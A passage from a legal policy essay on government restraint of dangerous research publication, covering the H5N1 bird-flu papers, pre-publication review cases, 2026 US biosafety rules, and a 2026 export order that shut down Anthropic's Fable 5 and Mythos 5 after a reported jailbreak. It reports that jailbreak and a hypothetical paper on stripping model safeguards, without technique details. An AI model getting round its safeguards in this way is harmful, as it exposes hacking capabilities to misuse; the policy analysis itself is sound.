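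In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers declared a moratorium on this kind of experiment. They planned to stop for 60 days (*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*), but the pause lasted a year (*Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?*). The moratorium applied to laboratory work and did not prevent anyone from publishing results they already had.

### The vote in March

The World Health Organization (WHO) convened experts in February to discuss the two studies. The researchers presented unpublished data, explained their results and then revised their manuscripts. NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned the researchers and received a classified briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications.

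The majority now thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They believed the findings could help health officials look for dangerous strains in birds and choose vaccines. They also worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered virus looked as dangerous as the original, so someone could misuse the paper in the near term. They doubted that viruses in nature would evolve as they had in the laboratory, and pointed out that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

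The board's general rule was to support open publication unless readers could directly misuse the information to create "a significant and near-term risk to public health and safety". That is close to Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case, which also required immediate harm, but Stewart added that the harm must "surely" result. The board also made an exception for risks so great that no benefit could justify them, which resembles Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb. Eighteen voting members with expert advice and direct access to the authors still disagreed about a basic fact, whether the new virus remained deadly, and a judge hearing an emergency application would have much less help.

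The promised system for sharing details privately never became a real alternative. In March the board still described a "critical need" for one and said many of the obstacles were legal. Without one, leaving the methods out of the papers would also have kept them from the health officials who were supposed to benefit.

On 19 April, NIH director Francis Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the government agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The months of waiting produced no vaccine or other protection, but they gave the authors time to explain their results and the board time to reconsider its estimate of the danger. A short review can therefore be useful even when there is nothing to repair, provided the reviewers learn something from it.

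### A licence to publish in *Science*

Fouchier also had to satisfy the Dutch government. Some Dutch officials wanted to block his paper outright, but no law let them. They turned to a 2009 European Union regulation on exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It covers listed viruses, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and technical information about them. The Dutch government treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export.

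In March 2012, the Dutch government told parliament by letter that it expected the researchers and journals to hold back the results while it considered four options, ranging from full publication to none. It had already issued a licence, under strict conditions, so that a small group of health experts could discuss the details at the WHO meeting in Geneva. Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence to publish. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, and he eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April, according to its letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie* (2012).

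*Science* published the paper on 22 June, seven weeks after Kawaoka's appeared. The European Society for Virology (2015) blamed the licence for the gap. That explanation is only partly convincing, because another eight weeks passed between the licence and publication, and the American board had asked Fouchier for clarifications it did not require from Kawaoka.

Erasmus sued to establish that it had never needed a licence. It relied mainly on the regulation's exemption for basic scientific research. In its guidance, Britain's Department for International Trade described such research as work done solely to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and not directed towards a specific practical aim. The European definition is slightly looser, because the work need only be done principally to gain such knowledge. Fouchier argued that he wanted to understand how H5N1 could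 start spreading between mammals. He also invoked an exemption for information already in the public domain, since his methods were well known.

On 20 September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research, that exemptions should be read narrowly, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work qualified for one.

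The last point is reasonable, because otherwise any researcher could escape the rule by choosing the right label. The first is harder to accept. Most experiments try to make something happen, and Fouchier made the virus airborne to find out whether it could become so. But Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier had weakened his own case by sometimes describing the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which sounds like a practical aim. The exemption therefore puts researchers in an awkward position, because funders want to hear that a project is useful, while a licensing office may treat its usefulness as a reason to control it. Charatsis finds in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that the scope of the exemption is contentious in Europe and the United States.

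In the summer of 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the Haarlem ruling aside without deciding whether Fouchier's work was basic research. The judges reasoned that Erasmus had applied for the licence and received it, so the lower court had had nothing to decide. That August the Dutch government told diplomats that the litigation had vindicated its approach, which was wrong because the only ruling in its favour no longer stood.

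Van der Bruggen thought that researchers still had to apply for a licence in practice. To get a ruling on the main question, an author would have to sue before applying or wait for a refusal, and either could delay the paper for years. The appeals court also did not decide whether the licence was "necessary" under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Nobody knew whether Fouchier could have published in a Dutch or European journal without a licence, although readers abroad would have seen the paper within minutes. The rule also applied only to listed pathogens. Fouchier pointed out that the list did not include H7N9, a different bird flu that had already killed 43 people in China, so a similar experiment on that virus would not have needed a licence.

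The European Union replaced the 2009 regulation in 2021 and kept the exemption for basic research. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, notes that research organisations must still get permission before exporting controlled items. A paper on how to strip the safeguards from an AI model does not obviously match anything on the EU's list of controlled items, but a paper that used AI to work out how to alter a listed virus might.

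### Agreeing to review in advance

The Dutch licence applied whether or not Fouchier had accepted it. A government has more freedom when the author has agreed beforehand to let officials read a manuscript. The leading American case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp worked for the CIA in Vietnam and had promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled against him 6 to 3, without hearing argument, and made him hand over everything he earned from the book.

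The unsigned opinion stressed that Snepp had held a position of trust and had access to secrets. The majority thought the CIA could place reasonable limits on its employees' writing even where the First Amendment would normally protect it. They barely considered whether the agreement was a prior restraint, and Justice John Paul Stevens criticised this in his dissent. But the ruling concerned Snepp's duty to submit the manuscript, and the majority said in a footnote that if the CIA had objected and he had not agreed to changes, the agency would have had to seek an injunction.

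An earlier appeals court decision about another former CIA officer, *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), set more definite limits by requiring the agency to respond within 30 days and barring it from blocking information that was unclassified or that the government had officially disclosed. Under these two cases, an author may have to wait for a review even when the reviewer has no right to remove anything.

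University researchers usually have no such access to secrets. In 1989 the NIH invited proposals for two five-year projects on an artificial heart, each worth about $1.5 million. The contract included a confidentiality clause covering preliminary findings that might lead people to "erroneous conclusions" dangerous to public health, or that might have "adverse effects" on the agency. A researcher had to give 45 days' notice before publishing such findings. If the official in charge of the contract objected, the researcher could file a claim, which the official then had 60 days to decide. An author could therefore wait 105 days or more before they could challenge a final refusal in court.

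Stanford rejected the clause. The government withdrew the contract and gave it to St. Louis University a week later. Stanford sued. In September 1991, in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan*, Judge Harold Greene called the clause a prior restraint and ruled for the university. He wrote that a restraint violates the First Amendment even if it is temporary. He ordered the government to give Stanford the contract without the clause.

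Greene distinguished the case from *Rust v. Sullivan*, a Supreme Court decision from four months earlier that allowed the government to forbid abortion counselling in family planning projects it paid for. Staff on those projects could still discuss abortion outside them, but Greene thought Stanford's researchers had no similar freedom because they could not discuss their preliminary results even on their own time. He also relied on the statement in *Rust* that funding conditions at universities must not be vague or too broad. He asked how anyone could tell when a finding was "validated" or what counted as an adverse effect on an agency. With these terms unclear, a careful researcher would publish nothing without approval. Greene also noted that the official who applied them did not need to be a scientist.

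His second reason is stronger. The government was paying for the project that produced the findings, so a condition covering them is arguably part of the project, even when a researcher discusses them outside working hours. Greene answered in a footnote that officials could not separate what the scientists had learned on the project from what they already knew without prying into their thoughts. The lead researcher, for example, had worked on artificial hearts for almost 20 years.

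The Supreme Court stated the general rule in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had offered money to fight AIDS abroad, but only to groups that adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The justices held, 6 to 2, that this requirement violated the First Amendment. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government may decide what a programme pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. Under that rule, a 30-day review of results from a funded experiment is much easier to defend than a review of everything the same laboratory publishes.

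The protection also depends on where the recipient works. In 2020 the Court held 5 to 3 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even when affiliated with American groups. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the terms of Erasmus's American funding required foreign institutions to follow NIH policies and relevant American regulations. If the NIH had included a publication review in those terms, Erasmus probably could not have challenged it under the First Amendment.

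Political opposition can also defeat these conditions. In February 2002 the Defense Department circulated a draft that would have required researchers to get its approval before discussing or publishing unclassified work it had sponsored. Hogan Lovells (2003) reports that the department withdrew the draft after academics objected. Universities often have policies against accepting such terms. Some federal contracts still require 45 days' notice and written consent before publication. The clause that imposes this also requires the agency to list the restricted types of information and explain the restrictions. That answers part of Greene's complaint about vagueness but leaves the decision with the agency.

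### Federal rules on dangerous biology

In May 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). Until a new policy was ready, it suspended federal funding for work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a virus or other biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread. The White House missed its own deadline for the policy (Reason, 2025) and issued it on 20 July 2026.

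The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might become dangerous, an independent body must review it, normally within 90 days, before an agency can fund it. That deadline applies to the funding decision, not to publication. If funded work unexpectedly falls under the ban, the researchers must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours, but the policy does not require them to withhold a paper about what they have already found.

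The policy gives no official a general power to delay publication. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and any limits on information that came with their funding. Journals "could consider" stricter review of such papers, but they do not have to.

An agency could still delay publication through the terms of a grant. Before a risky project receives money, its researchers must write a plan for reducing the danger. The plan may include notifying journal publishers before submitting a manuscript and managing how the researchers share information. Once the agency funds the project, the researchers must follow the plan. It could therefore require them to wait before publishing, although the policy sets no maximum wait, no standard for approval and no way to challenge the delay in court. In Greene's terms, a precise plan limited to the funded experiment would be easier to defend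 than a vague one.

The policy also directs institutions to "avoid public release of information compromising national security", along with several other kinds of sensitive information. It does not define what compromises national security, specify who decides, or clearly limit this duty to federally funded work. If an agency used this duty to hold back a paper funded by private donors, the university could cite *Alliance for Open Society*.

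A violation can end a university's current funding and make it ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance affects the government's decision to pay them, so they can be sued for false claims if they certify compliance untruthfully. Some universities may fear these penalties enough to hold a paper for internal review even if no agency has asked them to.

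Agencies have until January 2027 to write the policy into their rules and contracts, and the NIH said in late July, in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that it was working on this. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar safeguards, though ignoring that advice may affect later applications. The US Government acknowledges in the policy that Congress would have to take further action to stop dangerous research at every American institution. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes one bill that would create a board to review proposed funding, but the board would have no authority over researchers who never apply.

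The ban does not cover most work done entirely on computers, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves listed foreign countries, institutions or people. The ban can apply once researchers propose to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy calls for monitoring AI's use in hazardous biology but does not ban it.

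### Which AI researchers could be bound

Suppose the group that found the cheap way to strip a model's safeguards works at a university and has a federal grant for AI security. The grant could have required the team to give the agency 30 days' notice before publishing a working method, and required the agency to go to court within that time if it wanted a longer delay. Such a condition is narrow enough to avoid most of the faults Greene found. A condition covering any result that "might harm national security" would share many of the Stanford clause's faults.

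It may be hard to tell which results a grant covers. A team might use a federal grant for one student's salary, a company's donation for another's and a government supercomputer for half the experiments. If the privately funded student has the important idea, officials would have to trace where the idea came from, much as Greene warned in the artificial heart case. A grant could reduce this difficulty by naming the experiments and computing time it covers.

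Companies that sell AI systems to the government are in a similar position. A defence contract can restrict engineers from publishing what they learn from classified data or from tests they run for the military. A contract that required the company to submit all its safety research for review, including work paid for by other customers, would be much harder to defend. The government might argue that it has more freedom as a buyer than as a funder, a question *Alliance for Open Society* did not settle.

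The government has the most control over publication by people with security clearances who test AI models for it. An evaluator who uses secret information about biological weapons to question an unreleased model is closer to Snepp than to a Stanford professor. The agency can require her to agree to submit later writing about her work for review. If she then writes a paper on a public model using only open information, the agency probably could not remove anything under *Marchetti*, but her agreement might still require her to wait while it reviews the draft. If an evaluator works only for an AI company, the First Amendment does not stop the company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement.

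Funding conditions don't bind a laboratory that pays for its own research and has no agreement with the government. In the Stanford case, the government conceded that it could not have imposed the same restriction on scientists working without its money. It also cannot change an existing contract just because a researcher has found something alarming, although it can propose new terms at renewal. The threat of losing money worked poorly even against Stanford, which gave up a $1.5 million contract and won it back in court. A large AI company that gets its money from customers and investors would have less reason to accept such conditions.

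## The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two commercial AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without relying on any grant or contract. The Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

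### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

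On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave administration officials a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

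Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company must apply for a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination or any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. "Foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also applied to some of Anthropic's staff. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

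Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The order had lasted 18 days, three days longer than the restraint on the *New York Times* in 1971.

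### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side on X. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In his view, the jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" work. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed Mythos's level. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

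Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the software flaws it had exposed as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government had overreacted to it.

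The public evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company or people it consulted. The government published no assessment of its own. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call.

The government had a better argument that did not depend on these particular flaws. If one bypass worked, another might release the more dangerous abilities that Fable 5 shared with Mythos 5. Anthropic itself had said someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. But it suspected no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that applying this standard to everyone would stop all new releases.

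The suspension did give Anthropic time to work with the government and train a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. If weaker models could already do the same things, it is doubtful that this made anyone much safer. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

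### What the letter relied on

The Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018, is the permanent legal authority for the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something.

BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule that adds it to a list. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, in which it tells a single company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS had already used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China, HSF Kramer notes. Lutnick cited two provisions as authority for the letter to Anthropic.

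One was a section of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which directs the Secretary of Commerce to control emerging technologies essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls imposed "by informing a person that a license is required", wording that suits an is-informed letter. However, the section applies to technology that the government has identified under subsection (a), which calls for review by several agencies and a public comment period.

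Kessler told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said that is-informed letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. His explanation describes how BIS normally handles such letters, but does not show that anyone had identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5 under subsection (a). Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked about that identification on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

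The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for this concern, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on that ground. The department could reply that a ban limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade, because a Russian agent could open an account while pretending to be Canadian. But the order could be evaded in a similar way, because it did not prohibit American users and the agent could pretend to be one.

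### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both provisions apply only if something counts as an export, a reexport or a transfer. BIS defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. A release occurs when someone inspects an item in a way that reveals its technology or source code, or when people exchange that information in speech or writing.

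Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract. Her question goes to a server in the United States, which sends back an answer while the model stays there. If she moves to Boston on a work visa and asks again, nothing crosses a border, so the licence requirement depends on whether the answer releases the model's technology to her.

Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework "facially plausible". He argued that its reach depends on what the department was trying to control. Model weights fit the export rules best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some needed to fix the problem. Some of the models' answers might also qualify as technology, if they contain information needed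 to develop or use a controlled item such as software for cyberattacks. He thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is itself an export. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, is more sceptical. It cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. Fable's users never see its weights, design or source code. The essay also casts doubt on the theory about dangerous answers, because Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

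BIS's earlier positions support these doubts. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the software's technology or source code. All three were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would give BIS power over remote use. The bill would seem unnecessary if BIS could already regulate remote access, although Congress sometimes spells out powers that an agency already has.

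The department's best answer is that a rival can copy a model through distillation, by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, which is difficult but possible. The deemed-export rule excludes object code despite that risk, so the essay argues there is no reason to treat the risk of distillation differently.

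That comparison works for the programmer in Boston but less well for her colleague in Toronto, because the object-code exclusion does not cover software sent abroad. But Anthropic sends the colleague only an answer, and an answer about a contract reveals almost nothing about how the model works. The department had a reasonable claim to control the weights and perhaps some dangerous answers, but its claim to control every conversation with a foreigner was weak.

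### What a paper or an open model would have faced

The same regulations, however, do not cover unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further (15 C.F.R. 734.7). Posting on a public website is one way to publish under this rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The exclusion also covers sending a manuscript to foreign co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers with the intention of publishing it. Ron Fouchier needed a Dutch export licence to send his bird flu paper to *Science*, but he probably would not have needed one under this rule.

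The laboratory that found a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards could therefore post its paper without an export licence. The rule has exceptions for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files posted online that are ready to load into a machine that makes guns, but neither covers an AI paper.

Another exclusion, 15 C.F.R. 734.8, covers unpublished technology or software that comes out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The results must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily share, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions on them for commercial or national security reasons. A short delay to protect patent rights does not disqualify the work.

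If a university team accepts an agency's condition that it hold a paper for 30 days for national security reasons, its results seem to lose their exclusion from export controls until the restriction ends. During that time, the team could need a licence to explain the method to a foreign student if BIS has controlled that kind of technology. A team that posts its paper immediately avoids this problem, so the regulation gives researchers a reason to refuse a brief delay that officials might want.

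Openly released weights also appear to be outside the regulations, because anyone can download them. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the publication exclusion for Fable 5, but this seems unlikely to succeed, because hundreds of millions of people could use the model but could not obtain a copy. If Anthropic had posted the weights on 9 June, the department would have found it much harder to apply its letter to them. The law therefore gives officials less control over openly released weights, which cannot be recalled, than over a model its developer can still switch off.

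The outcome is less certain if BIS sends a letter the day before a planned open release. The weights would still be unpublished, so the regulations would apply to them. The developer could argue that posting them is publication and ends BIS's authority, but few companies would risk criminal penalties to test that argument. BIS could remove the doubt by adding an exception that keeps published weights under its authority, as it did for gun files. It would then be restricting publication directly, and developers would raise the objections that Daniel Bernstein raised against the encryption rules in the 1990s.

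In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a narrower control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced closed models on the control list. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the rule did not cover open-weight models because nobody can contain them after release. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown and Reddie both describe the result as a decision not to enforce it, so the entry may still be in the regulations. Lutnick did not rely on the entry, which covered only weights and not the use of a model over the internet.

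### A customer goes to court

Anthropic called the order disproportionate but negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, did sue. It makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

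MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the order exceeded the government's powers under three statutes: the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act (which sets general rules for federal agencies), and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the basis for most American sanctions). The summary does not mention a First Amendment claim. Legion came closest to a speech argument when it said that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials".

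That phrase comes from the Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), which stops the president from using the emergency powers act to restrict such materials, including books and films. The argument had an obvious weakness, because Lutnick had relied on the 2018 export law, which has no equivalent protection. The Harvard essay also describes the sanctions exemption as covering materials that already exist, whereas Fable 5 generates an answer only after someone asks for it.

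The amendment would matter more if a future administration used sanctions instead of export controls. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so it would be easier to argue that sanctions law reaches remote use of a model. But the government would have to explain why the model's answers were not informational materials, which the amendment exempts. Neither sanctions law nor export control law gives the government both clear power over remote access and freedom from that exemption.

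Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) faced another obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from APA review. Legion would probably have had to show that the department had acted entirely outside its powers, which is harder than showing that it had acted unreasonably. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) explains, so the court never settled the matter. An order that lasts a few weeks may often end before a judge can decide whether it was lawful.

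### The letter as a licensing system

If access to a running model is speech, Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get permission before speaking to a large part of its audience. The order falls well short of the Freedman safeguards. It was to remain in force until BIS changed or withdrew it, and the department did not go to court to justify it. Anthropic had to apply for a licence without knowing exactly what danger it needed to disprove. The order lasted a fairly short time, but Anthropic could not have known on 12 June that it would.

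The government would answer that the order was content-neutral, so the safeguards did not apply. The order covered two named models and a class of users regardless of what those users asked, much as the TikTok law covered one company's app regardless of what its videos showed. Anthropic could reply that the government feared what some answers would teach people to do. Even if the government won that argument, it would need standards clear enough for a court to review, as Chicago had for its park permits. The House members had to ask Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the restriction.

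The parties would also dispute whose speech the government had restricted. Foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights, and the order did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, so the government could argue that the company had chosen to cut them off. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. A week's notice might have given it time to keep some verified Americans connected, which would have burdened much less speech.

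Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An order with stated reasons, a 21-day limit and a quick hearing could have kept Fable 5 offline for just as long and been far easier to defend.

If access to a model is not speech, the Freedman safeguards would not apply and the department would need only a rational reason for the order. A report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model with serious hacking abilities would easily meet that standard, even if Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor. The arguments about the 2018 Act would remain, because they do not depend on the First Amendment.

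No court has ruled on those arguments, and the department has not given up the power it claimed. Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review that President Trump set up ten days before the letter.

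## Delays that AI companies accepted in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI delayed the general release of a model after talking to the American government. Later that year, after similar talks, OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret how they had found weaknesses in widely used encryption. No public order required either decision. A company may agree to wait because it thinks waiting is wise, or because it fears what officials will do if it refuses. The First Amendment restricts the government only if officials forced the company to wait, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they did.

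### The order of 2 June

President Trump set up the voluntary review in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework that AI developers could choose to join. The NSA would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer that joined would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating the most capable models before release.

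The 30-day period comes before the limited release to partners, and the order does not cap the time between that release and the public release. In May, Trump had walked away from a draft with a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and an early draft would have made the review compulsory.

The order's final text states that nothing in the section on new models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. This clause gives companies limited protection because it restricts only what officials may set up under that section, and another part of the order preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Commerce Secretary Lutnick therefore did not violate the order when he sent Anthropic the letter of 12 June. The order also creates no right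 that a company can enforce in court, so a company suing an official who treated the review as compulsory would have to rely on a statute or the Constitution.

Lawyers soon advised clients that refusing to take part might put them at a disadvantage. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, notes that the order contains no penalties, but says companies that stayed out might do worse in competing for government contracts or for places among the trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk national security scrutiny. Most large developers were already cooperating. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI, Anthropic,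 Google, xAI and Microsoft gave the government early access to models before Trump signed the order. Meta was the only holdout, and officials were reportedly urging it to join.

The administration completed the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had not published the text by 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Until it does, outsiders cannot check how officials are supposed to choose partners or what happens if a company and the government disagree.

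### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, a family of three models. OpenAI launched the models on 26 June for about 20 partners. It wrote that it had limited the launch at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It released the models to the public in July.

Accounts differ on whether the government approved OpenAI's partners or was only told who they were. OpenAI's announcement said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* also reports that the government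 approved the names. If OpenAI only told officials who the partners were, the arrangement resembled the present notice rule for encryption code. If officials could turn a customer down, OpenAI needed something very like a licence, with no published criteria and no deadline. Lee (2026) took the second view in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

OpenAI might have delayed the full release anyway. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been previewing the model for officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the launch. It had not expected a limit of about 20 customers, each approved by the government. A source told Axios in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic. But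 Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline because of Lutnick's letter. OpenAI said it accepted the limit because this was "the strongest path to broader availability", which may mean it expected refusing to cause a longer delay.

### Thinly veiled threats

The Supreme Court first dealt at length with this kind of pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from indecent reading. The commission could not ban books or punish anyone, but it sent notices to a book distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, listing titles it considered objectionable for readers under 18. In the notices, the commission thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation and reminded it that the commission could recommend obscenity prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the firm had done.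 The firm stopped selling the listed books and returned unsold copies, and four publishers sued.

Rhode Island argued that the distributor was free to ignore the notices. Justice Brennan, who wrote *Freedman* two years later, answered that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court held that the commission was running a system of prior restraint without the necessary safeguards. In the Pentagon Papers case, the justices invoked this opinion's "heavy presumption" against prior restraints.

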